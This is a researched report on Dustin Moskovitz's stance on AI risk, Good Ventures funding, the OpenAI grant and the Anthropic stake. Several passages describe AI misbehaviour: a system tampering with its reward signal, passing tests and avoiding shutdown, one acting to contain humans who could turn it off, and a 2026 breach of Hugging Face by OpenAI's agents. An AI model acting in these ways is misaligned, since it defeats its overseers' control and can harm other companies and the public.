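# Dustin Moskovitz's public stance on AI risk, Anthropic and Good Ventures funding since 2015

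## How did a global-health donor come to fund work on AI risk?

Dustin Moskovitz is an American software entrepreneur and, with his wife Cari Tuna, one of the largest private funders of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. He co-founded Facebook in 2004 with his Harvard roommate Mark Zuckerberg and three others, and was its first chief technology officer. He left in 2008 to found Asana, which makes project-management software and went public in September 2020. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025 but stayed on as chairman, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. In 2010 he and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, and the next year they started a foundation, Good Ventures. Its early grants paid for malaria nets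 and deworming, and it later came to fund AI work largely through its advisers.

### GiveWell and the structure of the giving

Tuna did most of the early searching. She left her job as a reporter at the Wall Street Journal to work on philanthropy full time, read about GiveWell in Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, and met one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, through a mutual friend. GiveWell studies the evidence behind charities, mostly in global health, and publishes a short list of recommendations with its reasons. Tuna joined its board in April 2011. That December, she announced $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell's first and second choices that season, in *Guest post from Cari Tuna*. She hoped Good Ventures' work would contribute to "significant, sustained reductions in poverty". A year later, Good Ventures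 gave another $2 million, including $1.25 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, according to its post *Year-End Grants to GiveWell's Top Charities*.

Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, wrote that the two organisations would "act as a single team", with a common priority list and a common process for funding requests. Each kept full authority over its own money, and they would act separately where they could not agree. Karnofsky also wrote that both were willing to consider any group and any cause. This mattered a good deal later, because GiveWell's own list favours programmes with a measured track record, and AI risk was very unlikely to qualify. The joint search for other causes, at first called GiveWell Labs, did not require such a record. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

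Formally, Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures decides whether to make them. In practice, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, staff typically send recommendations to a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, where the donor advises on spending) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of the fund's money. Good Ventures has no employees and relies mainly on Open Philanthropy's research.

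The donors were never independent of their advisers, though. The same page lists Moskovitz as chair of the five-person board of Open Philanthropy's nonprofit arm, alongside Tuna, the investment manager Divesh Makan, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who now runs the organisation. Good Ventures lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Makan as its own board, so the people who govern the foundation also held a majority on the board of the body advising it. They can overrule the staff, and in 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several causes.

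### An AI company first

Moskovitz invested in AI three years before his foundation made a grant to reduce AI risk. In August 2012, Good Ventures LLC led a $15 million funding round for Vicarious, a start-up trying to build machine intelligence on the computational principles of the human brain, and Moskovitz joined the company's board. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) reported that he had also taken part in the previous round.

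In an early statement about AI, quoted in the announcement by Vicarious (2012), Moskovitz was enthusiastic, saying the technology had "the potential to improve all lives and revolutionize every industry". He did not mention danger. Tuna came slightly closer, saying it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world", which implies that the wrong people could. The deal was not purely commercial, since Good Ventures LLC is a for-profit firm that donates its earnings to the foundation. Still, Moskovitz's seat on the board of an AI company gave him an interest in AI succeeding before he funded any work on its risks.

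### The 2016 case for AI as a cause

The inquiry into AI risk began as routine GiveWell research. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* was a "shallow overview", for which staff work on a topic for a fixed time and then stop. In March 2015 an update on Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause. The first grant, of $1,186,000, went in August to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then running a research competition on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk had given $10 million for the wider programme, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. In explaining the choice of cause, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called it plausible that machines would match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century".

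On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky published the full argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He assessed AI by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applies to any cause: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether money can help).

Importance was the main consideration. Karnofsky used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated, with "moderate robustness", at least a 10 percent chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and, with "high robustness", at least a 1 percent chance. He expected the results to be good on the whole but saw two ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. Authoritarians or terrorists might misuse the technology, or a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal. His example of the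 second was a machine that learns by maximising a reward signal and discovers that it can tamper with its own reward sensor and avoid being shut down. Such a system could look safe in testing and go wrong only once it had enough data and ability to discover this.

Karnofsky got from there to a funding priority with an expected-value argument. If the work has only a 10 percent chance of mattering within 20 years, its value falls to a tenth. He thought the stakes were more than high enough to make up for that when compared with any US policy cause he had examined, which implies they were more than ten times as large. His conclusion depends on accepting this way of multiplying small chances by enormous stakes, and he conceded that much of the reasoning was "highly debatable".

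It was easier to show that the field was neglected. Musk was the only other private funder of similar size that Open Philanthropy knew of, and he had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been about tractability, because he thought future AI would differ so much from existing AI that early technical work would be useless. He changed his view because he now took the shorter timeline seriously and had talked with researchers who could name concrete problems to work on. His team asked for conversations with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, seeking out sceptics in particular, and got 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

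Karnofsky listed the objections to his own case at length. His closest advisers and the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good) might be an echo chamber, alarming publicity could provoke premature regulation, and catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, which would make the early work look like a waste.

All of this reasoning came from staff. Karnofsky presented the views as his own and as fairly representative of the colleagues working on the cause, not as the donors'. Later that year, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put "major weight" on the judgment of individual leaders and program officers. The funding shows that Moskovitz and Tuna trusted that judgment, but not that Moskovitz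 shared the 10 percent estimate, or any other, in 2016.

Not all the staff agreed, either. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger admits to doubting at first that AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. A year earlier, Berger had called the 2016 argument "very prescient in hindsight". An organisation's praise for its own foresight deserves some scepticism, but Berger's initial doubts make this praise more credible.

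### Who got the early money

Most of the early grants went to building the field of AI safety, since there were few researchers to fund. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy reasoned that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a subject and make it easier for researchers to enter the field.

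Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical work on AI risk. MIRI received $500,000 in 2016, even though Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about its research agenda and found the technical quality of its work hard to judge. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates a further grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, to October 2017. Open Philanthropy described this grant as both a renewal and an increase. By then, the programme's largest grant by far was $30 million to OpenAI.

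Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* records a May 2018 award of about $1,135,000 over five years, shared by seven doctoral students chosen from more than 180 applicants. Open Philanthropy's largest AI recommendation that year, by its own account, went to a new policy institute at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and covered its first five years.

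Some of the small grants went to projects that grew. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. According to Berger's 2026 letter, it is now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), takes around 100 scholars at a time, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in the field. That figure does not measure how many would have entered the field without the grant.

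### Moskovitz's own ethics, and FTX

Moskovitz explained how he thinks about doing good in a Medium essay, *Works in Progress: The Long Journey to Doing Good Better*. The essay dates from around the turn of 2023 to 2024, because he ​discussed it with readers and referred to the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, in November 2023, as recent. He writes that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, often guides him as a philanthropist, and he calls it an "intellectual North Star". But he says that uncertainty makes it of little use in many situations, and in daily life he defers to fixed limits on what one may do, with "something more like virtue ethics". For example, he obeys the law without working out case by case whether breaking it would do more good.

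The first half of that fits Karnofsky's expected-value case for AI well enough, but the essay came some eight years after the first AI grant, so it is poor evidence for what moved Moskovitz in 2015. It was also aimed more directly at Sam Bankman-Fried, the subject of a section headed "When EAs Have Too Much Confidence". His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 when customers rushed to withdraw deposits that it had diverted to an affiliated trading firm. FTX's foundation, which had been the other large funder of work on AI risk, stopped paying grants, leaving Good Ventures as the field's dominant donor.

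Moskovitz did not think better vigilance would have prevented the disaster. He wrote that people can rarely force someone out of power without conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and predicted that the movement would miss the next scandal too.

### AI's share of the money

Annual reports are a better guide here than the public grants database. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) warned that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15 percent of the funds in 2024.

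Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported 2017 funding of about $95 million for the four main programmes (AI, biosecurity, criminal justice and farm animals), some $30 million for science, $7.5 million for effective altruism, $9 million for other global risks and $90 million for GiveWell's charities and incubation grants. These add up to roughly $231 million, of which AI received about $40 million, or 17 percent. If the OpenAI grant is excluded from both figures, AI's share drops to 5 percent.

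| Year | AI | All giving | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $40 million | about $231 million | 17% |
| 2024 | $168 million | over $640 million | about 26% |
| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about 35% |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | no full-year total yet | |

The AI figures from 2024 on come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the 2024 total comes from Open Philanthropy. The later percentages are rougher than the first. Both totals are minimums, so the true AI share is lower on that count. But the AI figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and any policy grants outside those categories would raise the share. Technical research alone accounted for $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, or only about 7 and 16 percent.

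Measured in dollars, AI was not a top priority in 2017, when GiveWell's recommendations drew more than twice as much. Karnofsky had promised in 2016 to give AI more senior staff time than any other cause, but said explicitly that this might not mean more money. Even in 2024, spending lagged behind the rhetoric. Berger judged that year's pace on technical safety "too slow", and blamed trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants.

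Coefficient Giving's AI funding then grew faster than the organisation had expected. In March 2026 Berger cautioned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Resolution, a new research organisation, received $160 million, nearly as much as the entire AI portfolio of 2024. Coefficient Giving is moving quickly mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be ready for them.

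Funding for global health has not shrunk to make room for AI. GiveWell had $175 million from Coefficient Giving set aside for 2026. Later that year, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a much larger pledge backed by Coefficient Giving. AI is now a top priority alongside global health, in money as well as in staff time.

Moskovitz's own share of the AI money is harder to determine. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total, leaving roughly $800 million from Good Ventures. AI received about 19 percent of Good Ventures' giving if all the outside money went to AI, and about 44 percent if none did. In March 2025 Berger still called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risk, and a year later described the foundation as "eager to accelerate" its overall giving.

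## What has he said about the danger of AI, its timing and slowing down?

Moskovitz gave a clear early statement of his view on AI timelines on 25 February 2023, in a comment on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Two days earlier, Karnofsky (2023) had announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he was stepping away to work on AI safety directly. A reader asked whether giving to longtermist causes would shrink with Berger in sole charge. Moskovitz expected it to grow, writing, "We're currently underfunding x-risk [existential risk] even without longtermism math".

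His two main reasons were that FTX's foundation was gone and that he had moved towards shorter AI timelines over roughly five years. Open Philanthropy had also spent less than its full "theoretical budget" in 2022. He described the view as "mostly shared" among himself, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger, who made such decisions together. In his own announcement, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within the decade at no more than 50 percent, though still too high for comfort. Moskovitz gave no number, but two days earlier he had written that the need for people with Karnofsky's knowledge was "urgent".

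### Existential risk without the far future

"Longtermism math" means counting the people who might live in the future. Moskovitz said that summer, in an interview in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, that some effective altruists use a figure of 45 trillion possible lives, several thousand times the present population. Multiplying by that number makes even a tiny chance of preventing extinction worth more than a malaria net.

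If you leave those people out, the sum is much smaller but still large. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* estimates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction is worth as much as saving about 7,000 people alive today, which charities like those GiveWell recommends could do for about $30 million. A $30 million grant for work on AI or pandemics therefore does as much good as malaria nets if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percent, and the essay says that much money could probably cut the risk by far more.

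Moskovitz's timelines matter to this argument because a catastrophe in 2100 would kill few of the people alive in 2023, while one in 2035 would kill most of them. He told Ferriss that he didn't like to go far into future generations because "in practice it doesn't matter that much". He thought the threats were "quite soon".

The argument is weakest on the size of the risk reduction, since nobody can measure a change of one in a million. In a reply to the EA Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one reader judged that existential risk is a contender for the top issue if only people alive today count, but not clearly the winner. Moskovitz made the weaker claim that the cause is underfunded, meaning the next dollar does more good there than where it would otherwise go. That can be true while global health still gets most of the money.

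In 2025 Moskovitz told Stratechery that in the era of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019, he had thought "this will never scale". The models couldn't do maths, and he saw them as "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for systems that recombine text without understanding it. He later reviewed his statements and found that he had been "totally wrong".

Around the time of his investment in Vicarious, Moskovitz dismissed effective altruists' fears about AI as "sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep a powerful system off the internet, turn it off if there was a problem, and never give it a terrible goal. He now calls the first idea "so dumb", because connecting a system to the internet is the first thing developers do. Somebody has also since built ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy the world. He recalled these early views years later, but they don't flatter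 him, which makes his account easier to believe. It also suggests that the people around his philanthropy were worried about AI before he was.

### Enthusiasm and fear in 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Moskovitz seems not to have signed it. Speaking of effective altruists who want a pause, he told Stratechery in 2025, "I'm not on that letter". He didn't say which letter he meant, but it was probably this one.

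A second statement, on 30 May, asked for much less. Its single sentence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, pointed out that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed this one. One could agree with the statement and still oppose a pause, which was roughly Moskovitz's position.

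He was also selling AI. On 1 June his company, Asana, launched a set of AI features, and in the announcement (Asana, 2023) he called Asana "an AI-first product now" and said that recent developments "play right into our core strengths". Eleven days later, in *Asana CEO*, an essay for Fortune, Moskovitz (2023) described how AI could protect people's concentration and take over their status reports. He wrote that his own worries "go well beyond the potential impact to work" and that he believed people would overcome them, but he didn't say what they were. In the longer version on Asana's site, *AI can make work more human*, he looked forward to a future that is "unimaginably good". The essay is partly an advertisement, so it is a poor guide to how much danger he saw.

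In the Ferriss interview, Moskovitz said he woke up every day amazed by what AI could do, and then thought, "I hope it doesn't kill us." He placed himself between the optimists and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for predicting that AI will end in disaster. He called the risks "very serious" but thought disaster less likely than Yudkowsky does, because he had more faith in humanity's ability to deal with the problem.

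Moskovitz expected biological risk to be the AI danger most people would accept. Someone trying to engineer a pathogen gets stuck at many points, and a language model can help them past each one. He thought the models of 2023 helped only a little, but that models might help a great deal in another "generation or two or three". People often compared this to nuclear weapons and asked what a government could control the way it controls uranium. He thought biology had no equivalent. A company that hosts its model can at least watch what customers do and cut them off, but anyone can strip out a model's safeguards once its weights are public.

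His second worry was alignment, the problem of getting a powerful system to respect human values. Like Karnofsky in 2016, he feared a system that avoids being shut down, but he thought almost any goal could make a system do this, since more resources and control help with almost any goal ("instrumental convergence"). A capable enough system might therefore act to contain the humans who could turn it off, even if it isn't conscious.

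Moskovitz said he was unsure when extremely powerful AI would arrive, suggesting "maybe next year" or "maybe 10 years from now". He agreed with the physicist David Deutsch, who wants no constraints on AI, that ordinary trial and error can solve the problems AI poses. But he disagreed with Deutsch about speed, because he thought societies usually get many decades to solve very hard problems and ten years was not obviously enough.

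Moskovitz compared AI safety to seatbelts and driving licences, which let people reach their destination without killing each other. He did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. He felt "pretty good" about OpenAI and Anthropic individually, and called their leaders "true believers in the safety issue". But he counted at least ten other developers, and noted that safety work takes time and money, so a careful company falls behind a careless one. He proposed persuading more of the laboratories to care about safety and getting them to talk to each other. That is a modest remedy for what he had just described as a problem of incentives, and he admitted that he didn't know how long the good situation would last.

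### "Pretty much a short timelines person"

In a Stratechery interview recorded on 10 October 2025, Moskovitz explained why he had stopped running Asana. He first said that he was an introvert who had never meant to manage people, and that 13 years as chief executive had exhausted him. He then said that his philanthropy had become larger and more urgent. He described himself as "pretty much a short timelines person", which in this field means someone who expects AI to match people at most work within a few years, and added that "these problems are now". He said biosecurity and AI safety "meet in a very dangerous world". Later he called the wish to focus on AI "probably the prime driver" of his decision. He had been disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's program officers but lacked the time to argue his side.

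Moskovitz softened the claim when his interviewer, Ben Thompson, pressed him on it. Thompson, whose own timelines were medium-term, objected to acting as if AI were about to take off. He argued that the previous US administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China on that assumption, and so had used up a measure that can be used only once. He asked what would happen if the wait turned out to be 10, 20 or 30 years. Moskovitz acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had been involved in the chip policy and allowed that this might be a legitimate disagreement. He said his timelines were "inclusive of short timelines", which made it worth acting, "but I don't know what's going to happen".

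So he took the possibility that AI would arrive early seriously, without being confident that it would. That is a good reason to fund safety research, which keeps most of its value if AI takes another 20 years, but a weaker one for export controls, which do lasting damage to relations with China even if the hurry proves unnecessary. To defend export controls based on timing, he would have to say how likely short timelines are, and he has not given a probability in these interviews.

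His view of the technology had also become more definite. He doubted that a bigger model alone would amount to superintelligence, and thought the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and divides up its work, would matter a lot. He thought no laboratory had much of a technical lead, so he expected that, "if we survive", there would be many powerful systems rather than a single winner.

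Moskovitz was mostly frustrated about regulation. He said Open Philanthropy's efforts had largely "gotten nowhere", and he responded to talk of a "patchwork of regulations" by asking, "Can we have one first?"

### Going slower to go faster

Thompson asked whether Moskovitz saw a tension between running a company that had to adopt AI aggressively and being the best-known donor to AI safety. "Superficially, yes", Moskovitz replied. He argued that AI would progress faster overall if developers went slowly, or at least slower than the industry was going. If they rush, he said, something bad happens, the public and customers recoil, and everyone loses more time than they would have by being careful.

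Moskovitz gave an example from customer support. A company that fires its support staff and installs a bot may find that the bot handles only 60 percent of the tickets, and conclude that AI is useless. He would give the bot the easiest half and check the results hour by hour, adding more tickets as it performs well. He was "most spooked" that impressive demonstrations usually ran without access controls, simply because they are easiest to build that way.

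All of this is also Asana's sales pitch. The company sells AI inside fixed workflows, with permissions and a record that colleagues can see, and Moskovitz, still its chairman, acknowledged that "that's the pitch we make". He didn't spell out a second conflict of interest, which is that slower progress at the frontier would give Asana more time. Investors fear that better AI will make companies like Asana unnecessary, and he was prepared to defend its position only "for the next few years".

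There is some reason not to make too much of the conflict. Moskovitz was calling the need urgent before Asana launched its 2023 features, and he doesn't want his customers to use less AI. He thought Asana was being "too cautious" about what it spent on AI for new users of its free product. To him, slowing down meant keeping control of the system, and he wanted plenty of AI within those limits.

More seriously, the argument doesn't carry over well from support tickets to frontier models. A bad answer to a customer shows up within the hour and a person can correct it, but an engineered pandemic couldn't be corrected that way. A company that botches its own support desk also bears the consequences itself, whereas a scandal at one AI laboratory would hurt all of them, including the careful ones. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to keep racing and hope that the others slow down. Moskovitz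 knows this problem well, and told Thompson that he had come to appreciate "Moloch", the rationalist community's name for competition that drives everyone to a result nobody wants. Enlightened self-interest may be enough to slow down a software company, but slowing down the laboratories would probably take an agreement or a law.

### "Something pretty bad"

In the same answer he predicted that "we're going to have something pretty bad happen", followed by a "chilling effect" that would hurt both Asana and the AI labs. He did not say when this would happen or what would count as "pretty bad", so the prediction is hard to check, but 2026 provides a first test.

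The best candidate for the bad event is a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). An AI company's agents breaking into another company is close to what Moskovitz feared when he talked about powerful systems with too few controls, though it falls far short of an engineered pandemic. The first half of the prediction came true if "pretty bad" covers a serious security failure.

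The second half has done worse. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. It is doubtful that this apparent chill is linked to the breach. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* places the call a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, and Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear how far the companies would go in limiting themselves.

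They kept releasing new models that autumn, and in November investors still put more than $80 billion into Anthropic in the largest stock-market flotation ever. This counts against the argument about going slower to go faster, which depends on accidents being bad for business. If investment continues after an accident, a laboratory that cares only about its own growth has little reason to slow down, and the case for slowing down has to rest on the danger itself.

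### Slowing down without a pause

Moskovitz gave his next major statement to The New York Times for an article on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the statement. "A.I. is moving too fast", he said. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He said he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". The Times also reported that he had worried in multiple social media posts that Anthropic, and AI generally, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

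Moskovitz's worry about racing was already central to what he told Ferriss in 2023. In an earlier exchange on the EA Forum about the grant to OpenAI, he had hoped that taking part "actually slowed acceleration". His fear of AI-assisted bioweapons also dates back at least to the Ferriss interview, as does his enjoyment of using AI, which by 2025 included building prototypes with Anthropic's coding agent.

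His confidence in the people running AI labs seems to have changed most. In 2023 he counted on conscientious leaders to resist the race and thought Anthropic was one of the companies doing it right. Three years later he named Anthropic first among the companies that should slow down. His timeline had also shortened, from one to ten years to problems that "are now", and he had left his job as chief executive largely for that reason.

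But he did not ask for a pause. The March 2023 letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training above a stated level. Moskovitz asked for slower development and an end to the competition, which would let training continue. His position is close to Amodei's in September but less detailed. Amodei had named a legal obstacle to coordination and a way around it. Moskovitz's statement to the Times does not specify a speed limit or who would enforce one.

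## Why did he back OpenAI and Anthropic, and what became of the Anthropic stake?

Moskovitz helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies he later asked to slow down, and the stated aim in both cases was safety. OpenAI received a grant through Open Philanthropy in 2017 that came with a board seat but no shares. He and Tuna invested in Anthropic themselves in 2021, and by the time the company went public, their stake was worth billions of dollars.

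### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it liked. Most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other director oversaw safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

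Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter enormously, and would have far more influence than groups working only on risk. It also expected that being close to such a company would help it understand the field and make safety research more respectable. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Vicarious, whose board Moskovitz had joined in 2012, was a possible third, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge.

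OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger idea of general support plus a partnership. That matters for the later argument about whether the grant did harm, because besides giving nothing, Open Philanthropy could have tried to pay for safety research alone.

Open Philanthropy also relied on advice that was less independent than one would like. It based its view of which laboratories were leading "in large part" on its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this and consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, but disclosure did not remove the need for a second opinion from people with no connection to OpenAI.

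Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. She and other directors removed Altman in November 2023, and she left after he returned. The whole case for the $30 million grant was the influence it would bring, so losing that influence was a bigger failure than anything that happened to the money.

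### "Effectively 0%"

Moskovitz defended the grant on the EA Forum when a reader asked what Open Philanthropy had done with the seat. The exchange took place before 20 April 2024 and probably after 23 February 2023, when he commented on Karnofsky's leave of absence.

He began with the benefits, and was vague about them. He was not sure what he could share for legal reasons, and he said it is hard to prove what any one director changes. At a high level, Moskovitz wrote, Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Then he turned to the possible harm:

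- He thought critics were wrong to believe that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. He gave "effectively 0%" to the possibility that it would not have started.
- After rereading messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner. It would then have brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. Alternatively, the other early funders might have given more.
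- OpenAI did not sell the seat because it was desperate. Young companies routinely give seats to major backers, and he recalled Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."
- He was therefore "quite skeptical" that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped that taking part had slowed it down.

A commenter replied that serious critics assumed OpenAI would otherwise have moved more slowly, because it would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from somebody else, not that it would have failed to start. This reading of the dispute seems right to me, and it makes the 0 percent figure much less important than it sounds.

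Another commenter argued that a little extra money can decide whether a laboratory succeeds at all. The commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has a 1 percent chance of producing a very impressive model. With these made-up numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. The commenter conceded that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. If it already had enough for 1,000 draws, it would almost certainly succeed anyway, and 30 more would add next to nothing.

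Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had watched Vicarious raise many rounds while it was purely a research laboratory, and each time it needed an investor who liked the story and some smaller milestones. OpenAI would only have had to replace $30 million, at any valuation, and did not yet need a model good enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. He added that OpenAI's original funders, including Musk, had promised "up to $1B", which it could in theory have drawn on.

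Moskovitz was right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which was founded two years earlier, in 2015. Open Philanthropy noted at the time of the grant that OpenAI had significant other funding. His account of Altman's attitude is harder to check because it depends on private conversations, though it fits with OpenAI having made the first approach. The benefits are the hardest to check. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and Moskovitz did not name one.

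His hope that the grant slowed things down depends on which of his two alternatives would have happened without it. If OpenAI would have run out of money sooner, the grant may have delayed the for-profit company and the investment that followed. If the original funders would have covered the gap, the grant made little difference to OpenAI's speed, so relying on their $1 billion promise weakens his case for a slowdown.

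In 2025 Moskovitz told Stratechery that researchers had seen the release of GPT-2 as dangerous because it accelerated the race: "it was the starting gun". OpenAI released GPT-2 while the grant was still running and Karnofsky sat on its board. It might have done the same without either of them, but if the race began during the partnership, it is hard to argue that the partnership slowed it.

Moskovitz's defence does not answer an objection Hoffman made in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Hoffman argued that the problem was the low price of the seat, which some people had called cheap because $30 million was only 3 percent of OpenAI's eventual endowment. If OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety venture. This becomes more plausible if Moskovitz is right that the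 money was replaceable. An endorsement from the main funder of AI safety would have been much harder to replace, and it could have helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI.

### Investing in Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to several former employees cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had thus lost confidence in OpenAI less than four years after the OpenAI grant.

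Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety, led the round, and Moskovitz was one of several other investors. The total doesn't show how much he invested. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists both men as investors, along with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and FTX, which invested $500 million in a later round.

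Open Philanthropy published its reasons for backing OpenAI at the time. The couple made the Anthropic investment themselves, and Moskovitz explained it to the Times more than five years later, when he was distancing himself from the company. He said they had wanted to promote safety and not racing. This is believable, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, but it relies on his memory.

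Moskovitz's personal connections to Anthropic's leadership predated his investment. In a comment from about 2025, he thanked "Daniela", almost certainly Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also credited Karnofsky with leading them to causes, including AI, that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. None of this is improper, but Karnofsky, Moskovitz's most important adviser on AI, was married to a founder of the company Moskovitz invested in.

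Moskovitz also became a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend board meetings without a vote and gave him less formal power than Karnofsky had at OpenAI. He still held the role in October 2025, when he told Stratechery that he was "in the boardroom" and knew all the players. By November 2026, the Times article reproduced by Jacobine described the role in the past tense.

### A tension he had not resolved

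When Thompson asked about Asana in the Stratechery interview, Moskovitz answered that "the harder thing" was his involvement with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who helps create AI capabilities may be creating dangerous ones. He thought this applied even to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which he compared to dual-use research in biology that can help cure a disease or spread one. He called this a "super real tension" that he did not feel "super resolved on".

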